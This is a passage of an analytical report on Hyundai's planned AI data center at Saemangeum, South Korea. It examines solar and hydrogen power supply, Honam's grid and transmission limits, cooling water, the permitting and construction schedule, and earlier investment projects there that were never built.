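The generating capacity Hyundai plans for 2035 would therefore produce more than enough electricity in a year for the data center the company has budgeted for, but the hydrogen plant would use most of it. That capacity would fall far short of supplying a full 500-megawatt site, which would need about 3.3 gigawatts of panels. At Haenam's density, those panels would cover 40 square kilometers, more than the whole industrial area in the revised Master Plan.

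If part of the 1.8 gigawatts is offshore wind, the average will be higher. For example, 1 gigawatt of solar and 800 megawatts of wind at a capacity factor of 30 percent would average 390 megawatts instead of 270. Wind would also help at night and in winter, when solar panels produce least.

### After dark

About 670 megawatts of solar panels would generate as much electricity in a year as a 100-megawatt data center uses. At noon on a clear day they might produce 530 megawatts, more than five times what the center needs, but at night they would produce nothing. Hyundai would have to sell, store or waste the surplus and get its nighttime power from somewhere else.

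Hyundai could avoid the problem by running the GPUs only when the sun shines, but expensive chips would then sit idle most of the day. A GPU running eight hours a day would have to earn about 7,500 won per hour of use to recover its price, compared with 3,100 won at 80 percent use. The electricity for one GPU costs much less, around 360 won an hour at a typical industrial price of 180 won per kilowatt-hour, so Hyundai can afford to pay extra for power at night.

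Batteries could move some of the solar power into the evening and night. Supplying 100 megawatts for 16 hours takes 1,600 megawatt-hours of storage. At an assumed price of 300,000 won per kilowatt-hour, the batteries would cost 480 billion won, more than a third of Hyundai's solar budget. The February plan does not mention batteries. They would also run out in bad weather. If clouds cut the panels' output to a fifth of its average for three days in the summer rainy season, the center would be about 5,800 megawatt-hours short, more than three times what the batteries could hold.

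Hydrogen can store energy for longer but wastes more of it, because converting electricity to hydrogen and back returns only about a third of the electricity. Hyundai's electrolyzer, running at full power for eight hours, would use 1,600 megawatt-hours. The hydrogen it made would yield about 530, enough to run the data center for a little over five hours. Hyundai has also promised the hydrogen to trams, buses and the smart city.

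The electrolyzer suits solar power better than the data center does because its operators can switch it off at night. But a 200-megawatt electrolyzer that ran only on a 200-megawatt solar plant would work at an average of 15 percent of its capacity, so each kilogram of hydrogen would have to cover a large share of the electrolyzer's cost. Hyundai will probably want to run it for longer, with either more panels or power from the grid. If it used grid power, the electrolyzer would compete with the data center for electricity.

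That leaves the grid as the only realistic source for most of the electricity used at night, at least when the center opens. The power would come from whatever plants were running at the time, including nuclear, gas and coal plants.

Hyundai could still call the data center renewable by signing contracts to buy as many megawatt-hours from solar and wind farms as the center used in a year, regardless of the time of day they were generated. In October 2024 Hyundai Motor signed a contract of this kind, agreeing to buy 610 gigawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year for 20 years from four Korean generating companies, according to KED Global's *Hyundai Motor signs Korea’s largest renewable energy purchase deal* (2024). That contract, then the country's largest, averages 70 megawatts. The data center at full load would need one almost 50% larger.

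Such contracts pay for new solar and wind farms, and Hyundai has until 2045 to meet its pledge to use only renewable electricity. But matching consumption with renewable generation over a year does not guarantee enough power at night, so KEPCO would have to provide a connection for the center's full load, however many panels Hyundai built.

This is why Hyundai's phrase "reliable, predictable baseload power" does not fit solar plants. Baseload is the demand that remains at every hour, and the word also describes power stations that run steadily enough to meet it. A data center is a typical baseload customer. Solar output stops every night, though at a predictable time. A solar plant could be one part of a baseload supply if it had large batteries and a firm grid contract behind it, but Hyundai has announced neither.

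### Wood Mackenzie's 2.3-gigawatt shortfall

The grid in the southwest may itself run short of power. The government and large companies plan an 800-trillion-won cluster of chip factories and AI data centers in Honam, the country's southwestern region. According to *South Korea's KRW 4,700 trillion AI and semiconductor mega-project*, published by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie on 9 July, the cluster could raise the region's peak demand from 11.8 to 19.1 gigawatts. Under current plans, the region will have only 16.8 gigawatts of effective generating capacity by 2030. *서남권 반도체 팹, 정상가동 위해 '원전 2기' 전력 필요* (박, 2026) equates the 2.3-gigawatt gap to about two large nuclear reactors.

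"Effective" capacity is roughly what a grid operator can count on when demand is highest, and solar panels contribute little to it. Wood Mackenzie calculates that closing the gap with solar alone would take 19.5 gigawatts of new panels in five years, so each gigawatt of panels counts as only about 0.12 gigawatts of effective capacity. Hyundai's 200-megawatt plant would therefore add about 24 megawatts. The region installed 679 megawatts of solar in 2025 and would need to install almost six times as much every year to close the gap this way, which Wood Mackenzie considers unrealistic without many more batteries.

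However, the forecast compares supply in 2030 with demand of 19.1 gigawatts, which is the figure for the cluster "once fully developed". Large chip factories usually open in stages over many years. By Wood Mackenzie's numbers, the region would have 5 gigawatts to spare in 2030 if demand stayed at today's level, so a shortfall would begin only after more than two thirds of the cluster's extra demand had arrived. If most of the chip factories open in the mid-2030s, Hyundai's data center could start with enough power in the region and face a shortage later.

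Neither Wood Mackenzie nor 박 mentions Hyundai's project. The project's 100 megawatts would be less than 2 percent of the expected growth in Honam's demand, so it would contribute little to a shortage. It could still suffer from one, because it would compete with much bigger customers for power and connections.

### Too much power in spring

Transmission is a more immediate problem than generation. In spring, when the sun is strong and few people need heating or air conditioning, the lines from Honam to central Korea cannot carry all the electricity the region could export, so new solar farms have trouble getting permission to connect. Despite this spring surplus, Honam could have too little electricity at the annual peak in a few years.

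A data center in Honam would use some of the spring surplus, but the solar farms that Hyundai wants to build would add to it. If 670 megawatts of panels produced 530 at noon and the data center used 100, other users or transmission lines would have to take the remaining 430. Matching the center's annual demand with solar power would therefore depend on lines that are already full when Hyundai would need them.

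Batteries would help here too. Wood Mackenzie says battery owners in Korea can earn money mainly through a central contract market, so investors have little reason to build more than the government orders. It recommends bigger orders or market reforms. It also suggests sending more power through existing lines, for example by raising their current limits when cool or windy weather keeps the wires from overheating.

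Asia Business Daily reported that experts at a forum in Seoul on 20 August heard that 30 of the 54 new transmission facilities in the government's previous power plan would probably be late. The government has passed a special law to speed up grid expansion, but Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether the law will overcome slow permits and local opposition.

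### Who else wants the power

In August the government raised its estimate of peak demand in 2040 because of the same large projects, to as much as 165 gigawatts, up to 26.8 gigawatts more than it had expected a few months earlier. 이준희 (2026) reports in *메가프로젝트發 전력수요 급증…2040년 최대전력 165GW까지 높인다* that planners now have to rework both the mix of power stations and the expansion of the grid. Park Wooyoung estimates that chip factories and AI data centers will use an extra 260 terawatt-hours a year, well above the 150 that 100 gigawatts of solar and wind would supply.

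Some of Honam's new solar power will go to the chipmaker SK hynix, from the Haenam plant due for completion in 2028. Saemangeum may also get large electricity users besides Hyundai. 김양근 reports that the revised Master Plan provides for some power and water infrastructure in advance, in case chip factories come there. This could help Hyundai if the power lines are ready before the factories, but the lines will have less capacity for a data center if the factories arrive first.

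Kim Byung-kwon, who directs the Green Transition Institute, told 비즈한국 that the government had announced its data center program without considering power and water. The government wants 8.4 gigawatts of data centers by 2029, and Kim said the discussions on the new national power plan, which ran until May, had not taken this demand into account. Kim mainly objects that Korea would give cheap electricity, land and water to centers that foreign technology companies use. This objection applies less to Hyundai, which says it needs the computing for its own products. Kim's warning about haste still applies, because a new data center uses the same amount of electricity regardless of who owns the chips.

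At the August forum, Lee Jongsoo, a professor at Seoul National University, proposed that the state secure the power before deciding where industries go. Hyundai partly followed this advice when it chose a region with plenty of sun, but it had not shown by then where the power would come from when the sun wasn't shining.

### Using the power where it is produced

The government has responded that data centers and factories should move to where the electricity is generated. Honam has long sent power to the Seoul region over long lines that people along the route oppose. On 29 June, Kim Sung-hwan, the climate and energy minister, said Honam's own chip industry would use this electricity instead, according to *기후장관 "서남권 반도체 공장에 전력 6.3GW·용수 65만톤 적기 공급"* (이한얼, 2026). Kim promised 6.3 gigawatts for chip factories in the southwest and said the government would introduce a special tariff for AI data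 centers and electricity prices that vary by region.

For Hyundai, the argument is sound during the day. A center at Saemangeum could use solar power that could not otherwise leave the region, and it would pay less for electricity if regional prices were lower. A 10 percent discount would save a 100-megawatt center about 16 billion won a year. The argument is weaker at night because chip factories also run around the clock, and factories using 6.3 gigawatts would leave much less of Honam's nuclear and gas power for others.

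The province hopes to organize the local supply through an RE100 industrial complex. The national government set up a task force on such complexes in July 2025 and proposed a special law that October, according to IEA PVPS, the International Energy Agency's research program on solar power. Regions will compete to have their sites chosen first.

On 8 September Jeonbuk brought together ten organizations, including Hyundai, KEPCO, Gunsan and the Saemangeum agency, in a working group to prepare its bid. According to 김양근 (2026), in *전북도, 새만금 RE100 산업거점 조성 속도낸다*, Hyundai is to share its expected demand for power and help find ways to supply renewable electricity and identify the legal exceptions they would need. KEPCO will advise on the grid. The group planned to meet monthly to discuss topics ranging from power sources to financing.

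The group sensibly includes the customer, the grid company and the landowners. But one of its tasks was to draw up a practical plan for supplying power, so no such plan existed in September. In November the province was still negotiating over the complex's designation. An RE100 complex could make it easier and cheaper for Hyundai to buy solar power from its neighbors, but the site would still need batteries or the grid at night.

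The government also plans a high-voltage direct current line along the west coast that would carry Honam's power to the Seoul region. Direct current loses less energy over long distances than the alternating current in ordinary lines. According to 김은재 (2026), in *‘메가 프로젝트’에 전력수요 지각변동*, the first stage, from Saemangeum to Seohwaseong, will go ahead, but the government may change the later stages because of the new demand in Honam. Wood Mackenzie thinks the full 8-gigawatt line may be bigger than necessary if Honam uses more of its own electricity.

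The line would help Hyundai by relieving the congestion that keeps new solar farms waiting, but its main purpose is to carry electricity away from Saemangeum. A stronger line from Yeongnam, in the southeast, would be more useful to a data center at night. Wood Mackenzie estimates that Yeongnam's effective capacity, much of it nuclear, exceeds the region's peak demand by 15.9 gigawatts, almost seven times Honam's predicted shortfall.

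The quickest remedy Wood Mackenzie lists is to keep Honam's Hanbit nuclear plant running. About 3 of its 5.9 gigawatts are due to retire by 2035, and a ten-year extension would preserve about 2 gigawatts, nearly as much as the shortfall. New gas plants are also possible, but turbines from the world market take five to six years to arrive. Hyundai controls neither option, though either would probably do more for the data center's supply in the early 2030s than the company's solar panels.

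### Ten gigawatts on paper

Jeonbuk also points to the plan to raise Saemangeum's renewable energy target from 7 to 10 gigawatts. At a capacity factor of 17 percent, 10 gigawatts of capacity would produce 1.7 gigawatts on average, many times what Hyundai's data center needs. Reaching 10 gigawatts with solar panels on land alone would take about 120 square kilometers, more than a quarter of the reclaimed area, so the plan also relies on offshore wind.

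Building has been much slower than these targets suggest. Gunsan city's project record describes a 2019 plan for two plants of 100 megawatts each, one on land and one floating on water. The land plant was paying dividends by March 2025. The city chose a developer for the floating plant only in October 2024, and that project is to run until the end of 2027. Its budget is 246.5 billion won, almost twice the land plant's. In July the Saemangeum agency set aside a site for connecting floating solar plants, 서울신문 reported, and this removes one obstacle. Still, Gunsan's 200 megawatts are due to take eight years, which is a poor precedent for a target fifty times as large.

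Korea South-East Power signed a memorandum on a hydrogen project at Saemangeum that would use surplus electricity when generation exceeds what the grid can carry, according to Energy Monitor. The project is at an early stage, but if built, it would compete for the cheap midday electricity that Hyundai's electrolyzer needs.

### Cooling water

Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. Blackwell racks use liquid cooling, in which pumps circulate a coolant past the chips in a closed loop. The heat then has to leave the building. Cooling towers remove it by evaporating water, while dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator, use very little water but more electricity.

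A typical data center that cools by evaporation uses about 1.8 liters of water for each kilowatt-hour of computing. At Saemangeum that would be about 3,600 tonnes a day, about as much as 12,000 people use at home. The government has promised the southwest's chip factories 650,000 tonnes a day, so the data center's share of the region's new demand would be small. A full 500-megawatt site would need about 18,000 tonnes a day. Hyundai has not said what type of cooling it will use. The revised Master Plan includes measures to secure water for industry, and in late October the province still listed water supply among the tasks it had to manage.

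### No announced connection or contract

On 29 October, two weeks after the data center passed its architectural review, 김양근 reported that power supply was on the same list. In their accounts of the Gunsan opening, 송 and 임 mention permits, companies and construction dates, but not a grid connection, an agreement with KEPCO or a contract to buy power for the center. Hyundai may have applied for a connection without announcing it, as companies often do. The working group's task was to match Hyundai's demand with a supply, which suggests that the main terms were still open in the autumn.

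*Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how Korean authorities increasingly treat available grid capacity as a condition for large new users of power. A building permit therefore does not guarantee that the data center will get the electricity it needs. A grid impact assessment is one way to check capacity, but Hyundai has not announced the result of any such assessment for Saemangeum.

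KEPCO could probably supply the first phase from the existing grid if it had a suitable substation nearby or built one in time. The 100-megawatt load is small next to Honam's peak demand of 11.8 gigawatts, and the chip factories that could cause a shortage do not exist yet. A 500-megawatt site would be harder to supply because it would need a larger line and would probably reach full size just as the chip factories were starting up. Minister Kim said at the August forum that a data center might take two to three years to prepare, but that electricity infrastructure takes much longer.

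## Whether it will be built on schedule

Hyundai plans to start building in March 2027 and open the data center in early 2030. At the end of October, vice chair Chang Jae-hoon told visiting lawmakers that speed was the most important part of the project, 김양근 reported. By then the data center had passed one official approval step, its architectural review.

| Step | Target date | Status in early December 2026 |
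|---|---|---|
| Architectural review | October 2026 | Passed on 16 October |
| Founding of two SPCs | November 2026 | GPU company apparently founded, other unclear |
| Building permit | End of 2026 | In progress |
| Tenancy contract for the plot | Alongside the permit | No signing announced |
| Detailed design | Before groundbreaking | No completion announced |
| Start of data center construction | March 2027 | Planned |
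| Start of solar and hydrogen construction | End of 2027 | Planned |
| Start of robot cluster construction | 2028 | Planned |
| Completion of main facilities | 2029 | Planned |
| Regular data center service | Early 2030 | Planned |
| End of the whole investment | 2035 | Planned |

### What has to happen before March

The Saemangeum Development and Investment Agency runs most of the remaining official steps. It announced the start of the architectural review on 24 September, according to 김한식's *새만금개발청, 현대차그룹 'AI 데이터센터' 건축심의 본격 착수* (2026). The plans were for a two-story building with 101,950 square meters of floor space on a plot of 150,312 square meters, about 13 percent of the site Hyundai announced for the whole Saemangeum AI Valley.

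The agency appointed a committee of 25 outside experts and five officials. Seven members were traffic specialists, because a building of this size can cause congestion. Others covered structural safety, landscape, construction and disaster prevention. The committee reviewed the plans in writing and approved them in about three weeks, which suggests the agency can work as quickly as it promised. 김한식 does not list power supply among the committee's fields, so the approval is little evidence that the center will have electricity.

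The agency aims to finish the building permit by the end of 2026 and is handling the tenancy contract at the same time. In a Korean industrial complex, this contract sets out what a company may build and operate on its plot. The complex's manager can usually cancel it if the company does not start building within two years. By early December neither the agency nor Hyundai appeared to have announced a permit or a contract, though the agency still had most of the month left.

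The land also needs work. On 29 October, the Korea Rural Community Corporation, the state company that prepares land at Saemangeum, showed visiting lawmakers its plan for Hyundai's site. Reclaimed ground can sink under a heavy building, so builders usually have to compact it or drive piles to firmer layers. 김양근 does not say when the corporation will hand over the data center's plot. A late handover could delay construction even if Hyundai had its permit.

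Hyundai is responsible for the design and for founding the SPCs. Because the detailed design and main permits are to come after the SPCs are founded, Hyundai had only about six weeks between the middle of November and the agency's deadline for the permit. The schedule is possible because Korean builders can get a permit with less detailed drawings and complete the construction drawings afterwards. They normally submit the final drawings and the building contract when they notify the authority that they are about to start construction. If the data center SPC is to own the building, it must be founded in time to sign that contract.

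The center also needs a grid connection. According to 비즈한국's *Why the Push to Move 'Power-Hungry' AI Data Centers to Rural Areas*, projects that request 10 megawatts or more must go through a grid impact assessment, and the authorities can use the result to refuse them power. No company applied in the first four months of the scheme's trial in 2024. Hyundai could break ground before it knows whether it will get power, but it would risk completing a center it could not operate.

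A permit in January or February would not necessarily delay the planned March start. Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, began building its AI data center in the southeastern city of Gumi about two months after the city approved it. At that pace, Hyundai could receive its permit in mid-January and still start in March.

### Is 2030 a delay?

In February the plan was to start the data center and the solar plants in 2027 and complete them in 2029, according to Particle.news' *Hyundai Signs MoU for 9 Trillion Won Saemangeum AI, Robotics and Hydrogen*. In October Hyundai gave a completion date of early 2030, which looks like a delay of up to a year, but that same day Gunsan city still expected the main facilities to be complete in 2029, 임 reported.

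The two dates probably refer to different events. After construction, technicians have to install the server racks, test the cooling and backup power, and get thousands of chips to work together on one job, which can take several months. Hyundai's phrase "regular service" also suggests a trial period before the official opening. A building completed in the second half of 2029 could therefore open in early 2030 without any change to the February plan.

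However, Gunsan may have just repeated the February date, and Hyundai has not explained the difference. Hyundai also has not published a month for completion, so the building could be delayed by several months within 2029 without missing any announced target.

The dates for the full 9-trillion-won plan differ more. Two days before the February signing, The Financial News' *Hyundai Motor Group to Invest 9 Trillion Won Over Five Years* (2026) reported that Hyundai would spend the money within five years, citing National Assembly member Ahn Ho-young's description of meetings with the company. In October, Jeonbuk province gave 2035 as the end date. This is probably not a delay, since Hyundai's February statement already had solar construction continuing to 2035. Ahn or the newspaper may have applied the period of Hyundai's wider investment program to Saemangeum. With a 2035 end date, Hyundai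 could spend part of the 9 trillion won after 2030 and still be on schedule.

Solar and hydrogen construction should begin at the end of 2027, about nine months after work starts on the data center, and construction of the robot cluster should begin in 2028. A 200-megawatt solar plant usually takes one to two years to build, so the first one could be ready before the data center opens.

임 gives no separate starting date for the smart city. 김양근 reported in November that the city would be in Saemangeum's planned waterfront district and that the province wanted to link it to an AI pilot city, which the government intends to designate in 2027. The smart city therefore depends on a government decision as well as on Hyundai.

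Because the data center comes first, Hyundai could complete it on time and later shrink or cancel the rest of the project, which accounts for 3.1 trillion won. Jeonbuk would then lose the robot factory's jobs.

### How long other Korean data centers take

Hyundai plans to take a little under three years from groundbreaking to regular service. Other Korean companies are working on data centers of a similar size, about 100 megawatts.

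GS broke ground at Donghae on 28 November and plans to finish a 100-megawatt center there in the second quarter of 2028, according to Faisal (2026), in *South Korea Breaks Ground on Asia's Largest AI Data Center*. That would take about 18 months, half the time Hyundai has planned. The rest of the first phase, 1.2 gigawatts in total, is due to be fully operational in 2029, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export* (2026).

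According to *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi* (Nam, 2026), Samsung SDS announced its Gumi project in January 2026, obtained the city's approval in late August and had begun construction by 2 November. The center will start with 60 megawatts, has room for 120, and is due for completion at the end of 2028. Samsung SDS took about ten months from announcement to construction, compared with the 13 months Hyundai would take.

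The closest match in size is the data center that SK and Amazon's cloud business began building in Ulsan in August 2025. They originally planned to open the first 41 megawatts in November 2027 and reach 103 megawatts in February 2029.

| Data center | Power (MW) | Construction start | Target | Approximate time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS Donghae, first center | 100 | November 2026 | Second quarter of 2028 | 17–19 |
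| Samsung SDS Gumi | 60 | November 2026 | End of 2028 | 26 |
| SK and Amazon, first part | 41 | August 2025 | November 2027 | 27 |
| SK and Amazon, full size | 103 | August 2025 | February 2029 | 42 |
| Hyundai Saemangeum | About 100 | March 2027 | Early 2030 | 34–36 |

At Samsung SDS's pace, Hyundai would finish its building in May 2029 and have more than half a year left for installation and testing. If it took as long as SK and Amazon planned for their full 103 megawatts in Ulsan, it would not be ready until September 2030. But its first 20,000 GPUs would need only about 40 megawatts, which it could have in June 2029 at the Ulsan pace. It could then open on time and add the rest later, which its promise to install GPUs in phases allows.

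These are all targets, and builders' targets tend to be optimistic. For example, in July GS expected to have 1.2 gigawatts in operation by 2028 and another 1.2 in 2029, according to w.media's *Gangwon and GS sign agreement for 2.4 GW AI data center campus* (2026). By November, before construction began, it had moved the first 1.2 gigawatts to 2029.

The Hyosung Group, which makes heavy electrical equipment, opened a 30-megawatt data center in Seoul on 16 June, according to *Hyosung launches hyperscale AI data center in Seoul* (Lee, 2026). The opening came about five years after Hyosung formed a partnership with ST Telemedia Global Data Centres in 2021. Hyundai wants to build more than three times that capacity within four years of its February memorandum. However, Hyosung's five years probably included a search for land, while Hyundai had a site from the start.

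Donghae also shows that a groundbreaking can leave important questions open. GS already has power infrastructure near the site, though it was running at 30 percent of capacity because new transmission lines were late. When construction began, GS still had not named the center's power supply or tenants, according to Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026). Hyundai could likewise hold its ceremony in March 2027 without a firm electricity supply. Three years is reasonable for a two-story, 100-megawatt building, but the power line could take longer.

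### Companies that signed and did not build

Companies with tenancy contracts at Saemangeum have often not started construction. In September, the office of Kim Mi-ae, an opposition member of the National Assembly, analyzed Saemangeum agency data and found that 18 of the 79 companies with contracts in the industrial complex had not begun building (신, 2026, *새만금 드라이브 걸지만… 입주계약 기업 18곳 ‘첫삽’도 못떴다*). Those 18 had promised nearly 8 trillion of the 14.6 trillion won that all 79 planned to invest.

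The failed projects tended to be the bigger ones. The 18 companies had promised an average of about 440 billion won each, compared with about 110 billion for the 61 that had started. Hyundai's data center, at 5.8 trillion won, is far larger than either average. The comparison has limits, because some companies may still build, and an opposition politician had a reason to publicize the figures. But the figures come from the agency's records and cover companies that had gone a step further than Hyundai had by early December.

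These figures also put an earlier success in selling land into perspective, because selling land is much easier than getting buyers to build on it. In May 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *Companies Flock, Land Sale Rate Hits 90%* described a complex that was running out of land. The head of one company there, Baekgwang Industry, praised its electricity and wastewater services and worried about future shortages of space. Some of that confidence was justified, as Doosan already had a fuel cell plant there.

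The best-known broken promise is Samsung's. In April 2011 the group signed a memorandum with the national government and the province to invest more than 20 trillion won in a green energy complex at Saemangeum, where it would make products such as solar cells and wind turbines between 2021 and 2040. In 2016 Samsung told the province that it would not go ahead, having cut back its solar and other new energy businesses after they did badly. Because Samsung had signed only a memorandum, the province could not hold it to the promise.

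Samsung's plan was weaker than Hyundai's in that construction was ten years away when Samsung signed, which gave it a long time to lose interest. Hyundai plans to start 13 months after signing and has already put a building through review. But both groups chose a technology that was growing fast at the time, and demand for AI computing could also change before Hyundai finishes.

SK's 2020 plan is a closer precedent because it also involved a data center. That November, two SK companies agreed to invest about 2 trillion won in data centers and a start-up complex in return for the right to develop 200 megawatts of floating solar power. The first data center buildings were due by 2024, but SK did not build them on time. The floating panels needed a new high-voltage connection to the grid, and the organizations involved could not agree on its cost or find a builder for it. Without the connection,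 SK could not earn money from the solar farm that was supposed to make the investment worthwhile.

Hyundai needs such a reward less because it wants the computing for its own cars and robots. It could still face the same physical problem if its solar plants or the data center have to wait for a grid connection.

The state has missed dates at Saemangeum too. The land ministry adopted its basic plan for the airport in 2022 and meant to start construction in late 2025. A court canceled the plan in September 2025 over the risk of bird strikes, and the appeal court upheld the ruling in November 2026. The case shows that a court may cancel a project even when it has official approval and the province's full support.

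After 35 years, people in Jeonbuk call Saemangeum "hope torture", a phrase 김양근 used to open a report on the new Master Plan. A state company is preparing Hyundai's plot, which at least avoids the old reliance on private developers to pay for reclamation.

### What it would cost Hyundai to withdraw

Hyundai has done more than Samsung had when it gave up, but most of its steps so far would be easy to undo. The Gunsan office has a small resident staff and could close within weeks. 최 reported that Hyundai has also set up a special unit for the project. The unit helps with the schedule but would not bind the group to its plan if the group's interests changed.

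The investment decisions are a more serious commitment, though Hyundai AutoEver will pay over several years and may still change its schedule. The financing for the first GPUs also binds the state and private lenders, but the chips can run in another building. If Hyundai abandoned Saemangeum after buying them, it would have to renegotiate with the state but would keep most of the chips' value.

Founding the solar company was also inexpensive. The company will have much more at stake once it orders panels, because 200 megawatts would cost about 340 billion won at the prices paid at Haenam. But it could sell the electricity to other customers, so building the solar plant wouldn't commit Hyundai to a data center.

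Government subsidies would give Hyundai a small extra reason to finish. In May, Jeonbuk offered regulatory exemptions and investment subsidies of up to 100 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Support System in Motion*. The subsidies would equal less than 2 percent of the data center's budget, but Korean authorities can usually demand them back from a company that doesn't invest as agreed.

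Politics may matter more. Hyundai made its promise in front of President Lee, whose term ends in June 2030, a few months after the center is due to open. The government will want it open by then, and Hyundai depends on the government for permits and cheap loans. But Samsung also signed with the national government, and it withdrew under a different president. Hyundai will have less incentive to please this government if the project runs past mid-2030.

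Withdrawal becomes expensive once Hyundai pays for things it can use only at Saemangeum, such as the building, its cooling system and its high-voltage connection. If the building costs 1.3 trillion won, roughly the minimum for 100 megawatts, and the spending is spread evenly over 33 months, Hyundai will spend about 40 billion won a month. After three months it would have spent more on the building than AutoEver has promised to invest in the GPU company. Hyundai had not announced a construction contract by early December.
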